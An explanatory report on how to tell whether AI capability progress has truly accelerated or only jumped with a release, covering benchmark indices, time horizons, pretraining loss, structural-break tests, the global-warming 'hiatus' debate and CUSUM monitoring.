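# Telling a lasting acceleration in AI progress from a release-driven jump, without hindsight

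## What a lasting change of pace is, and how AI capability is measured

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind release new models several times a year, and outside groups score the models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. On several measures, the best scores plotted against release date rose in a roughly straight line for a while. The line then appeared to bend upward, once in 2024 and again around the turn of 2026. People who study these charts disagree about whether AI progress really sped up at those dates, and whether any speedup was lasting.

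The disagreement matters because many researchers expect AI to do more and more of the work of improving AI, which from outside would look like a faster pace. But a single strong model, several releases in one spring, or a new set of benchmarks can also tilt a chart for months, so a recent bend in the trend is hard to judge. Several years later it is usually clear whether the change lasted, because newer results have either stayed on the steeper line or fallen back.

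### Four shapes

A short equation covers most of what can happen to such a chart:

y(t) = a + b·t + δ·1[t ≥ τ] + γ·max(0, t − τ) + noise

Here y(t) is the score at time t, in years, a is the starting score, and b is the old rate of progress per year. The change point, τ (tau), is the date at which the process behind the scores changes. Analysts can't observe τ directly, so they estimate it, and their estimate is called the change date. If they choose that date by looking at the data first, an ordinary significance test becomes far too easy to pass. The expression 1[t ≥ τ] equals 0 before the change point and 1 from then on, so δ (delta) is the number of points that the series gains once and keeps. The expression max(0, t − τ) is zero until the change point and then counts the years since, so γ (gamma) is the extra progress per year. After τ, the series rises at a rate of b + γ. Dividing that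 rate by b gives the slope ratio, which is 2 if the pace has doubled. Noise is the remaining variation, which comes from measurement error and from some models turning out better than others of the same date.

In a spike, δ and γ are both zero. One or a few models land well above the line, later ones return to it, and the equation treats the deviation as noise. In a level shift, δ is positive and γ is zero, so capability jumps and then keeps growing at the old rate. In a slope change, γ is positive. A curve that keeps steepening does not fit the equation, because its pace rises the whole time and no single τ marks the change.

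An example with invented numbers shows how long it takes to tell these patterns apart. Suppose the old line stands at 130 and gains 6 points a year. The spike and the level shift each add 5 points, the slope change adds 8 points a year, and the steepening curve starts at the old pace and doubles it every year.

| Years after the change | Old line | Spike | Level shift | Slope change | Steepening curve |
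|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 135 | 135 | 130 | 130 |
| 0.5 | 133 | 133 | 138 | 137 | 134 |
| 1 | 136 | 136 | 141 | 144 | 139 |
| 2 | 142 | 142 | 147 | 158 | 156 |
| 3 | 148 | 148 | 153 | 172 | 191 |

On the first day, a spike and a level shift look identical. After six months, the level shift is still ahead of the slope change. The steepening curve, which people worry about most, shows up least at the start. It is only three points above the old line after a full year, although it eventually rises far above the others.

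In practice, spikes are even harder to recognise than the table suggests, because analysts usually chart the frontier record, the best score reached by any model up to a given date. The record cannot fall, so after a freak result it stays flat until the old trend catches up. For a 5-point spike on a trend of 6 points a year, that takes ten months.

A lasting acceleration can also combine a one-off jump with a steeper trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a report from a research group that tracks AI trends, found both a jump and a trend two to three times steeper among reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI released the first of these models in September 2024. In later figures from Epoch AI, which use data from 1 September 2026, the line for older-style models rises 6 points a year and the line for reasoning models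 14. The two lines are about 4.7 points apart in mid-September 2024. Epoch fitted separate lines to the two kinds of model, so these figures match the equation only loosely, but they put the jump, δ, at about 4.7 points and the extra slope, γ, at about 8 points a year. At that rate, the extra slope took about seven months to add as much as the jump, so until the spring of 2025 most of the gain over the older trend came from the jump.

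Only the steepening curve resembles a takeoff, a period in which AI speeds up AI research enough that the pace of progress keeps rising. If better AI makes research faster, the pace depends on the level of capability already reached. Growth is exponential if the pace is proportional to that level, and hyperbolic if it is proportional to the level's square. A hyperbola reaches infinity at a finite date, and Epoch AI includes one among its candidate curves as a "singularity" model. Both cases assume that AI's help more than offsets the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement. If it only offsets that difficulty, the line could stay straight even while AI does much of the research.

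A change in slope does not by itself show such feedback, because a new training method can raise the pace once and leave it there. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of running notes opened in 2024, nostalgebraist (2024) wrote in November 2026 that the slope roughly doubled at the 2024 bend and was roughly constant before and after it.

The slope alone also doesn't show why it changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises an assessment of Anthropic by the evaluation group METR as finding that progress was about twice as fast as before, and that AI's own research work was probably responsible for most of the gain. That would be a slope change partly caused by AI, but it would not establish whether the pace will keep rising. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the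 confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Determining whether acceleration is self-sustaining requires a model of the feedback, which Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham took up in July 2026, according to METR's *Notes*. Even a steepening curve would not by itself prove a takeoff, because spending that grows faster and faster could produce the same curve.

### Three measures

Developers build a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing and code. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to a good result, such as a correct answer or a program that runs. Much of the ability of reasoning models comes from the second stage. The measures below differ in which stage they reflect.

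The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single score, which Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. It exists because individual benchmarks wear out. Early models score near zero on a hard test, later ones score near 100%, and the test separates models only in between. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, stitched the tests together with one formula:

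score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and a model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Ho and colleagues fitted all the unknowns at once to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. This allows two models to be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, provided other models' scores link the benchmarks.

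The formula does not determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding a constant to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does multiplying both by a positive constant and dividing the α values by it. For the ECI, Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) to 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) to 150, so one point is a twentieth of the distance between them. On this scale, GPT-4 (March 2023) is at about 126 and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) at about 162. Because the formula is fitted to all models and benchmarks together, a new benchmark result can change the scores of old models. A claim about the past should therefore state its data vintage, meaning the data as they stood on a given date.

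A single number leaves out information about a model's abilities. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark, and worse on one that involved images, than their overall capability predicted.

METR's time horizon uses a more familiar unit, the time a task takes a skilled person. METR records or estimates this time for a set of tasks, mostly in software and research, then has a model attempt them and fits a curve of its success rate against task length. The time horizon is the length at which the curve shows the model succeeding half the time. Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main developers, explained in January 2026 that this is the amount of human labour the model can replace at 50% reliability, not how long it can work alone, and that models usually finish such tasks much faster than people do. The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of work. METR found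 horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software.

Understanding AI puts GPT-2 at about two seconds and GPT-5 at around three hours, a 5,400-fold increase, or between twelve and thirteen doublings.

Pretraining loss measures only the first stage of training. The developer takes text that the model has not trained on and checks, piece by piece, how much probability the model gave to what came next. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of the negative logarithm of those probabilities. Lower is better, so a speed-up in progress is a steeper fall in loss. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of what AI can do comes from this one process of training a predictor, and that we should therefore track progress in that process. OpenAI's figures, as given in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026),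 are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model. If those are natural logarithms per piece of text, the typical probability given to the correct next piece rose from 37% to 47%.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, describe the test material behind this series as a fixed set of OpenAI's own code. Using the same material makes the 13 models' results comparable with one another, but not with other developers' results. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that developers cut text into pieces differently and train on different data, and that both affect the result.

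Pretraining loss also excludes the effects of reinforcement learning by design, as Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. These effects can be large. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. So if one measure bends and another doesn't, they don't necessarily contradict each other, because they may be tracking different stages of model development.

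### Whether a line bends depends on the axis

A horizon of one hour that doubles every seven months reaches two hours, then four, eight and sixteen. On a plain axis the curve steepens, because the successive gains are one, two, four and eight hours. On a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, the same figures form a straight line. The doubling time stays at seven months throughout, so the apparent acceleration comes only from the choice of axis.

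Raw benchmark scores have a similar problem. If capability rises in equal steps along the S-curve above, a model's score goes from 12% to 27%, 50%, 73% and 88%. Progress seems to speed up and then slow down, even though capability rose steadily.

Shifting an axis or stretching it evenly can't create or remove a bend in a trend. If Epoch AI had anchored the ECI at 0 and 100 instead of 130 and 150, every slope would be five times as large, but the slope ratio would be the same. A transformation that stretches some parts of the axis more than others, such as taking logarithms, can create or remove a bend. The ECI's anchors therefore don't matter for questions about acceleration, but its S-shaped formula does, because it determines how much a gain at the top of the range counts compared with a gain at the bottom.

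The ECI and the logarithm of the time horizon agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line to their capability score and the log horizon, and it explained 85% of the variation (R² = 0.85). Steady progress on the index thus corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon. If the log horizon grew exponentially, the horizon in hours would grow double-exponentially, which is a far stronger claim than most people mean when they say that progress is accelerating.

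No scale is inherently the right one. Epoch AI uses the log horizon because progress is close to linear on it. Choosing a scale on which past progress is straight and then checking whether new results depart from that line seems a sensible convention. But a short, noisy record can look straight on more than one scale. Analysts have to choose the scale before seeing the new results, because choosing it afterwards often lets them produce or remove a bend in the trend.

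### Few releases, wide errors

Epoch AI's September 2026 data contain 13 frontier records by reasoning models between September 2024 and June 2026, about seven a year. Each score is uncertain. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a width equal to five or six months of progress at 14 points a year. If the slope rose by 8 points a year, as in the example above, then after three months there would be perhaps two new records, and the frontier would be only 2 points above the old line, well within the error of a single score.

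Time horizons are worse in this respect. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that range is eleven times the bottom, which is about two years of progress if horizons double every seven months. Comparisons between models are somewhat tighter, Kwa notes, because the same tasks push their errors in the same direction. But measurement has become harder as models have improved, because few tasks are long enough to test the best ones. In the full title of METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

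Waiting would provide more useful data, but if a warning comes a year into a takeoff, people lose a year in which they could have acted. Kaplan writes that because alignment (whether AI systems reliably have the aims their makers intend) is so uncertain, labs must not allow recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, without human oversight. False alarms also do harm. Pachocki has proposed that labs agree on limits tied to loss and other measurements, and hold back at each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Under such a scheme, a mistaken reading could halt useful work for nothing and make the next warning easier to ignore.

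A detection rule can reduce delays or false alarms, but it can't avoid both. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, a simple rule detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months when noise was moderate and all models sped up. However, it also signalled an acceleration, on average, in 38% of simulated histories that contained none.

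## Testing for a change when its date was picked from the data

Even when progress is steady, a noisy chart usually contains some stretch that looks faster than the rest. An analyst who picks out that stretch by eye and then tests whether it is steeper has used the same data twice, and ordinary significance tests don't correct for this. Economists and statisticians developed corrections between 1960 and the 1990s, and climate scientists later needed them in disputes over whether global warming had slowed or sped up.

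The methods below apply to a finished record that the analyst tests once. An analyst who repeats the test after every new result needs different thresholds.

### A date fixed beforehand

The economist Gregory Chow published the basic test in 1960. The analyst names a date before looking at the series, then fits one line to all the results, another to those before the date and another to those after it. The gaps between a line and the actual results are its residuals, and the sum of their squares (SSR) measures how badly the line fits. Stock (1994), in *Unit Roots, Structural Breaks and Trends*, gives the test statistic in this form:

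F = [SSR_all − (SSR_before + SSR_after)] / [(SSR_before + SSR_after) / (T − 2k)]

T is the number of results, and k is the number of coefficients that may change. A straight line has two, its level and its slope. Two separate lines always fit at least as well as one, so the top of the fraction measures how much they improve the fit. The bottom measures the scatter that remains. (Many textbooks also divide by k.)

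If nothing changed and the series is long, F follows a chi-square distribution with k degrees of freedom, where k is the number of coefficients that may change. F then has a 5% chance of exceeding 3.84 if k is 1, or 5.99 if k is 2. Suppose that 40 results have an SSR of 100 around a single line and 80 around two lines. F is 20 ÷ (80/36), or 9.0. That is well above 5.99, so the analyst can report a change, provided they fixed the date in advance.

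### Trying every date

If an analyst runs ten independent tests at the 5% level on data where nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Picking the sharpest bend on a chart and then testing only that date has much the same effect as testing many dates and reporting only the best one.

However, tests at different candidate dates on the same chart are correlated. With 40 results, moving the date from just after the 20th result to just after the 21st shifts only one result across it. In a test for a change in the average, with independent noise, the before-and-after differences at those two dates have a correlation of 0.95. Even for dates after the 10th and 30th results, the correlation is 0.33. A search that leaves out the first and last 15% of the results covers 29 dates. If the tests at these dates were independent, the chance of a false finding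 would be 77%. The true chance is much lower, but it depends on the length of the series, the range of dates and the type of change, so analysts usually need a simulation to find it.

The economist Richard Quandt proposed in 1960 computing F for every date in a range and using the largest value. Stock recounts that for many years nobody knew how large to expect that value to be when nothing had changed. Donald Andrews published a table of thresholds in 1993. A correction, *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 2003), replaced them with more accurate ones based on 100,000 simulations instead of 10,000. It also fixed an error in the thresholds for eight coefficients, which had been too low and gave false alarms in 8.4% of cases instead of 5%.

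These are the 5% thresholds when one coefficient may change:

| Dates searched | F must exceed |
|---|---|
| One date, fixed in advance | 3.84 |
| Middle 2% of the series | 4.60 |
| Middle 10% | 5.65 |
| Middle 50% | 7.87 |
| Middle 70% | 8.68 |
| Middle 90% | 9.71 |

Analysts usually search the middle 70% of the series, leaving out 15% at each end because a line fitted to very few results is unreliable. The 1993 table gave a critical value of 8.85 for this case, since corrected to 8.68. An analyst who searches that range in a long series but still uses 3.84 gets a false alarm a little over 40% of the time, about the same as the chance of at least one false alarm in ten independent tests.

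When two coefficients may change, searching for the date raises the threshold from 5.99 to 11.72. The F of 9.0 in the example above is therefore significant only if the analyst fixed the date beforehand.

For charts of AI capability, these thresholds are only a rough guide. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, notes that Andrews assumed explanatory variables whose statistical behaviour stays the same over time, but calendar time, the explanatory variable in a trend, keeps rising. A more practical problem is that trimming excludes the most recent months, which are often the ones people want to know about. A series that starts with GPT-4 in March 2023 and ends in December 2026 covers 45 months, and 15% of that is almost seven months. If the results are evenly spread, the search has to stop in mid-May 2026.

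### Several changes at once

If AI progress sped up twice, a search for a single change can place it between the two real dates. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed a method for finding several changes in the 1990s. For a given number of changes, it finds the dates that minimize the total sum of squared residuals (SSR) across all segments.

There are 9,139 ways to place three changes among 40 results, and the number grows quickly with more changes. But the 40 results contain only 820 unbroken runs, so the analyst can fit a line to each run once, then use dynamic programming to build the best division of the whole series from the best divisions of shorter parts. To choose the number of changes, the analyst tests whether one is better than none, then whether two are better than one, and so on, using thresholds that account for the search over dates.

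Bai and Perron's method also gives an interval for each date. Stock explains that this interval shouldn't be formed from every date at which F passes Andrews's threshold, because the threshold is calculated assuming no change, while an interval for the date assumes that there was one. A longer record doesn't necessarily fix the date precisely. The error approaches zero as a share of the whole record, but the number of results between the estimated and true dates need not shrink to zero.

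The date of a change can be uncertain even when the change itself is obvious. Rahmstorf, Foster and Cahill (2017), in *Global temperature evolution*, applied a related method to temperature records that began in the nineteenth century. In NASA's record, warming resumed around 1969 after a slight cooling, at about 0.018 °C a year. The 95% interval for the date ran from 1964 to 1975.

Another way to choose the number of changes is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC. The analyst computes this quantity for each candidate model and keeps the model with the lowest value:

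BIC = −2 ln L + p ln N

L is the likelihood, or how probable the observed results are under the fitted model. N is the number of results, and p is the number of estimated quantities. Adding segments always improves the fit, which lowers the first term, but it also raises the second. In *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet* (2024), Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues count two extra quantities for each change if the lines must meet, the new slope and the date, and three if they need not, because there is also a new level.

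In the example with 40 results, two separate lines lower the first term by 40 × ln(100/80), or 8.9. The three extra quantities raise the penalty by 3 × ln 40, or 11.1. BIC therefore favours the single line, in agreement with the threshold for a searched date.

The two approaches don't always agree, because BIC has no fixed false-alarm rate. For lines that meet, the extra penalty is 2 ln N, where N is the number of results. The penalty is 5.1 with 13 results and reaches 8.68, Andrews's threshold for one coefficient, only at about 77. So on short series, BIC is roughly more lenient than a 5% test that allows for the search. This matters for Epoch AI's use of BIC to divide its own trends into segments, because capability series are short.

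### Was 1929 a known date?

In the 1980s, economists disagreed about whether an economy returns to its old trend after a shock. If it never does, the series has a unit root, meaning that each year's value is last year's plus the usual growth and a new shock that never fades. In this report's terms for AI trends, every surprise would be a small level shift.

Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, argued that the standard tests could mistake a steady trend with one break for a unit root. Perron therefore allowed for a fall in level at the 1929 crash, treating its date as known. An earlier version of the paper, *The Great Crash, the Oil Prices and the Unit Root Hypothesis* (1987), reports that allowing for this fall was enough to reject a unit root in 11 of 14 long American economic series. Allowing for a change in slope after the 1973 oil shock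 was also enough to reject one in postwar output.

Zivot and Andrews (1990; journal version 1992), in *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock*, objected to treating the two break dates as known. Economists regard 1929 as a turning point largely because output collapsed afterwards, so the choice of 1929 already depends on the data. Zivot and Andrews instead estimated the break date from the data and used thresholds that allowed for this. The evidence against a unit root became weaker for many of the series but stronger for several others, including industrial production and both nominal and real output. Perron's conclusion therefore survived in part, but much of the support for it had depended on treating the date as known.

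The same problem arises when someone dates a change in AI progress to a well-known release. An analyst could use the ordinary threshold if they had predicted beforehand, from the way reasoning models work, that progress would speed up once OpenAI released the first one in September 2024. An analyst who noticed a bend in late 2024 and then looked for a release to explain it could not use that threshold, because developers release models so often that almost any bend would have a plausible candidate nearby.

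### A pause in global warming, then a surge

Global temperatures seemed to level off after 1998. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change put the trend for 1998–2012 at a third to a half of the trend for 1951–2012, according to *Has Global Warming Slowed Over the Last Decade or Not?* (IEAGHG, 2017). Risbey (2018) notes that more than two hundred articles discussed this "pause" or "hiatus", with varying definitions. The starting year had a large effect on the trend, because a strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, had made 1998 exceptionally hot, and a trend line that starts at a peak tends to look flat.

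Rahmstorf and colleagues measured how much the choice of period mattered. In HadCRUT4, a British temperature record, warming ran at 0.0172 °C a year from 1972 to 2000 and at only 0.0030 °C a year from 2001 to 2014. If nothing had changed, a single 14-year period drawn at random would have had less than a 2% chance of showing a trend that low. But people had singled out this period because its trend was low. Rahmstorf and colleagues therefore simulated 10,000 histories of 43 years, each with the old trend and the old amount of noise, and found that 31% contained at least one 14-year stretch with warming at least as slow.

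In NASA's record, the corresponding share was 73%. For another supposed slowdown, from 2000 to 2012, it was 96%, so finding no such period would have been more surprising than finding one. These figures probably understate the effect of the search, because the simulations took the length of the period as given, when people had also chosen that after seeing the data.

Rahmstorf and colleagues compare the mistake to testing dice. Two ones on the first roll would be some evidence that a pair of dice is loaded, because fair dice do this on average only once in 36 rolls. In 25 rolls, though, fair dice have about a 50% chance of showing two ones at least once.

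They also criticised trend lines that don't join up. Many charts of the pause showed one line ending around 2000 and another starting at a different height. Comparing only the slopes makes the change look more convincing than it is, because it ignores the freedom to choose a new starting level. Chow's test accounts for this. For a break in 2001, it gave p-values of 0.0635 for HadCRUT4 and 0.295 for the record from the US agency NOAA. The p-value is the probability of a test statistic at least this large if nothing had changed. Neither result is significant at the 5% level, even before allowing for the choice of date. When Rahmstorf and colleagues required the lines to meet, none of the five records they examined showed a change with even 80% confidence.

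For temperature, lines that meet are also more physically realistic. But AI capability can jump, because one release may be much better than anything before it, and requiring the lines to meet then causes a different error by making the jump look like a steeper slope. Suppose the old line is already well known and the level shifts by 5 points, as in the invented example in the previous section. If an analyst fits a new line that has to start from the old one, a year of evenly spaced results makes the jump look like 7.5 extra points a year, almost as much as the 8 added by the real slope change in the example. The apparent extra slope falls to 3.75 after two years and 2.5 after three. Lines that need not meet avoid this error, but the analyst then has to use the higher threshold for two coefficients.

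After a series of very hot years, the debate turned to whether warming had sped up. Beaulieu and colleagues examined four temperature records up to 2023 and found no change in the trend after the 1970s in most of their analyses. In the British record, the largest apparent change since 1970 came in 2012, when the slope rose 53%, from 0.019 to 0.029 °C a year. They divided the difference between the slopes by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty, and got 1.53, which is below the threshold of 2.007 for a date fixed in advance. They had picked the date by searching the data, so they also simulated 100,000 series with no change and ran the same search on each, which gave an even higher threshold of 3.108.

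This result didn't show that the warming rate had stayed constant, because a substantial change could have gone undetected. For the change to be significant, the slope after 2012 would have had to reach 0.039 °C a year, slightly more than double the earlier rate. Smaller changes take more years of data to detect. For a surge that started in 2010, the smallest detectable increase was 84% with data to 2024, and would be 58% with data to 2030 and 39% with data to 2040. For a surge that started in 2015, the smallest increase detectable in 2024 was 133%.

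These waiting times don't apply directly to AI. Typical year-to-year noise in the British record is about as large as five years of warming. Measurement error in a recent Epoch Capabilities Index score corresponds to only a few months of progress, although differences between models released on the same date add more noise. In both fields, a change near the end of a series is hard to detect because few results follow it.

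To check how unusual 2023 was, Beaulieu and colleagues also fitted their model to earlier years only. The 2023 temperature was above the 99th percentile of the model's predictions in all four records. Yet adding 2023 to the data did not produce a detectable change in the trend, since one extreme result at the end of a series is weak evidence about the slope.

In March 2026, Grant Foster and Stefan Rahmstorf reported that warming had accelerated significantly. Their data ran to 2024, only one year more than Beaulieu and colleagues had. The important difference was that they first estimated and removed the effects of El Niño, volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun. According to Carbon Brief's *Pace of global warming has nearly doubled since 2015, study says*, Beaulieu had used the same statistical method without that step. With less noise in the series, three tests detected an acceleration.

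In *How robust is our accelerometer?*, Lenssen (2026) considers the methods generally sound but points out that the unadjusted temperatures still show no detectable acceleration. The tests treat the adjustment for natural variation as exact, although it is an estimate, so they probably overstate the certainty of the result. Live Science's *The warming trend nearly doubled after 2014* reports that Robert Lund, a statistician who worked on the 2024 study, also remained less sure that warming had sped up. Still, removing known sources of noise helped more than waiting another year would have. People who study AI progress could benefit in the same way, as long as they don't choose their corrections based on which ones produce a bend in the trend.

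### Short series, correlated errors and unequal noise

The standard thresholds assume a long series with independent errors of equal size. Capability series usually fail on all three counts.

Fitting two separate lines to Epoch AI's 13 frontier records by reasoning models takes four coefficients, which leaves nine degrees of freedom for estimating the noise. Even for a date fixed in advance, this raises the 5% threshold for F from 5.99 to about 8.5. Trimming 15% from each end still allows a break with as few as two results on one side, and a line always fits two points perfectly.

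Correlated errors mean that a result above the trend is likely to have another one after it. Beaulieu and colleagues describe this with a first-order autoregression:

ε_t = φ ε_(t−1) + Z_t

Here ε_t is the error at time t, φ (phi) is the share of the previous error that carries over, and Z_t is new, independent noise. If φ is 0.5, the average of a long series is only about as precise as the average of a third as many independent results. Several good results in a row may then reflect a single lucky error that carried over. When Beaulieu and colleagues deliberately ignored the correlation in the full British record, their search found extra changes after the 1970s, including an apparent acceleration in 2012. All the changes after the 1970s disappeared when they modelled the correlation. One reason to expect correlation in AI results is that a developer often builds several models on the same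 base model, so they share its strengths.

Unequal noise can make false alarms more or less common. Suppose 30 older results and 10 newer ones have the same average, but the newer ones have twice the spread. A test that assumes equal noise and looks for a change in the average at a date fixed beforehand gives a false alarm about 14% of the time instead of 5%. If the older results have twice the spread instead, the rate falls below 1%, and the analyst is more likely to miss a real change. For time horizons, the first case is more likely, because the newest models are the hardest to measure.

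A bootstrap can deal with much of this by replacing the standard thresholds with ones made for the particular series. The analyst fits a trend with no change, then creates thousands of artificial histories by adding noise that resembles the residuals. They can preserve correlation by resampling the residuals in blocks of neighbouring results or, as Beaulieu and colleagues did, by simulating noise from a fitted autoregression. They can preserve unequal noise by keeping each residual at its own date and flipping its sign at random. They then repeat the whole analysis, including the search for a date, on every artificial history. If the strongest bend in the real series is larger than the strongest bend in 95% of the artificial ones, it is significant at the 5% level.

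The program has to repeat every choice the analyst made that depended on the data. For a frontier record, each artificial history should contain all the models, not just the record-holders, so that records arise as they did in reality. If the analyst tried both joined and separate lines, or several starting dates for the chart, the program has to try them too. It also has to repeat the choice of measure. Someone who tests three independent measures at the 5% level and reports whichever one shows a change has a 14% chance of a false finding, even if they handle the dates correctly in each.

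However, a bootstrap can't reliably estimate how often exceptionally good models appear from only 13 residuals. If such models are more common than they are in this sample, the artificial histories will contain too few of them, and the threshold will be too low.

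## Watching for a change as results arrive

Someone who follows AI progress month by month gets a new score every few weeks and has to decide each time whether to report a change of pace. Each time they rerun the ordinary test on the longer series, they have another chance of finding a change by luck.

Suppose an analyst tests after each result, at the 5% level, whether the average deviation from the old trend differs from zero. If nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 8% after two results, 14% after five, 19% after ten and 25% after 20. It rises more slowly than it would with independent tests, but it never stops rising. Measured in units of one result's noise, the sum of n deviations has a standard deviation of √n, so the test gives an alarm when the sum passes 1.96√n. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the sum keeps returning to about √(2n ln ln n), which eventually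 exceeds 1.96√n or any other fixed multiple of √n.

In *Monitoring Structural Change*, Chu, Stinchcombe and White (1996) applied this theorem to the tests economists then used for structural breaks. They wrote that repeating such a test each time new data arrive signals a nonexistent break with probability one.

Monitoring methods instead limit false alarms across the whole series of results. Some control the average run length, which is the average number of results before a false alarm. Others control the probability of ever raising a false alarm. Either way, a stricter limit means a real change takes longer to detect.

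### Page's running total

E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum (CUSUM) method in 1954 for inspecting factory output. In the university course *Statistical Process Control*, Bourazas (2026) develops the method in steps that also work for a chart of AI capability.

The analyst turns each new score into z, its distance above the old trend divided by the standard deviation of the noise. Simply adding up the z values doesn't work, because the total wanders further and further from zero even when nothing has changed. The analyst therefore subtracts a constant, k, from each z, which pulls the total down while results are ordinary. They also reset the total to zero whenever it would go negative, so that a long ordinary stretch can't hide a later change:

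S = max(0, previous S + z − k)

The alarm goes off when S passes a chosen level, h. The best k is half the size of the shift the analyst wants to catch, so k is 0.5 for a shift of one standard deviation. If the noise is normally distributed, z − 0.5 is then the natural logarithm of how many times more probable the result is if the average has risen by one standard deviation than if nothing has changed. When S reaches 4, the results since the last reset are e⁴, or about 55, times more probable under the shift. In 1986, George Moustakides proved that no rule with the same average run length has a shorter worst-case average delay for a shift of the chosen size.

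The software company SAS publishes average run lengths for many versions of the rule. These are for k = 0.5, with delays counted in results:

| Alarm level h | Results per false alarm | Delay for a shift of 1 standard deviation | Delay for a shift of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39 | 4.5 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 118 | 6.4 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 335 | 8.4 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 931 | 10.4 | 2.6 |
| 6 | 2,553 | 12.4 | 3.0 |

Each step up makes false alarms almost three times rarer and delays detection of the small shift by about two results. That delay is fairly minor if results arrive daily, but for AI models two results may take four months.

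The rule also gives a rough date for the change, which is the first result after S was last at zero. In a simulated series of 20 samples in Bourazas, the average rises at the 11th sample. The alarm goes off at the 13th, although no single sample is extreme enough to stand out. But S was last at zero at the seventh sample, so the rule dates the change to the eighth, three samples too early.

### A spike, a level shift and a doubled slope

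Suppose the old trend is 14 points a year, the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, and a developer releases a model every two months. The analyst uses k = 0.5 and an alarm level of 4. The table shows S after each release, leaving out the noise. In the first case, a single result is 6 points above the old trend. In the second, the level rises permanently by 6 points. In the third, the slope doubles to 28 points a year, starting two months before release 1.

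| | Release 1 | Release 2 | Release 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single high result | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Level shift | 2.5 | 5.0, alarm | |
| Doubled slope | 0.7 | 2.5 | 5.5, alarm |

A result 6 points above the old line has a z of 3, which adds 2.5 to S. If it was a spike, each ordinary result that follows lowers S by 0.5, and the alarm never goes off. After a level shift, the second release adds another 2.5, which brings S to 5 and sets off the alarm, since the threshold is 4. A doubled slope puts the first three releases 2.3, 4.7 and 7 points above the old line, so S rises slowly at first and passes 4 after six months. If the slope had risen by only half, to 21 points a year, the alarm would have gone off at the fifth release, after ten months.

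If S was at zero before the spike, the spike still has about a one in five chance of leading to an alarm, because noise in the same result or the next few can add the missing 1.5. *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination* (2026) notes that CUSUM methods which assume roughly normal noise often perform poorly when the data contain outliers. In *Changepoint Detection in the Presence of Outliers*, Fearnhead and Rigaill (2016) recommend limiting how much any one result can count, and show that without such a limit a sufficiently extreme result can always mislead the method. A crude version for this example would cap z at 2, so that a spike would add at most 1.5. The level shift would then take three releases to detect instead of two, and the doubled slope four instead of three.

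An interval of 335 results between false alarms, or 56 years at six releases a year, assumes independent noise of constant size. Bourazas takes a rule designed to give a false alarm every 200 results and lets half of each error carry over to the next, which cuts the interval to 38. If the standard deviation of the noise doubles, the interval falls to about 15. The usual remedy for correlation is to model it on the old data and run the CUSUM on the residuals.

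The rule also assumes that the old trend is known, which is probably the weakest assumption for AI. Suppose the analyst estimated the trend from 12 releases over two years. The slope then has a standard error of 1 point a year, and the line extended a year past the last of those releases has a standard error of 2 points. That is as large as the noise in a single result, but it affects all the new results in the same direction. If the line is 2 points too low, every model looks one standard deviation better than expected, and the rule gives a false alarm after only 8.4 results on average.

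### Monitoring against a stable baseline

Chu and colleagues designed their procedures for an analyst who has to estimate the old pattern. The analyst fits a line to data from a training period, then checks whether new results in a monitoring period still agree with it. These terms are now common, and *TWIN* (2025), a more recent monitoring method, uses them. Chu and colleagues' fluctuation procedure re-estimates the line's coefficients as data arrive and compares them with the training estimates. Their CUSUM procedure instead adds up the forecast errors, without Page's resets.

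In both procedures, the alarm boundary widens over time, so that the total chance of ever crossing it by luck stays near a chosen level such as 5%. For a known trend and normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, one boundary of this kind is:

√((n + 1)(6 + ln(n + 1)))

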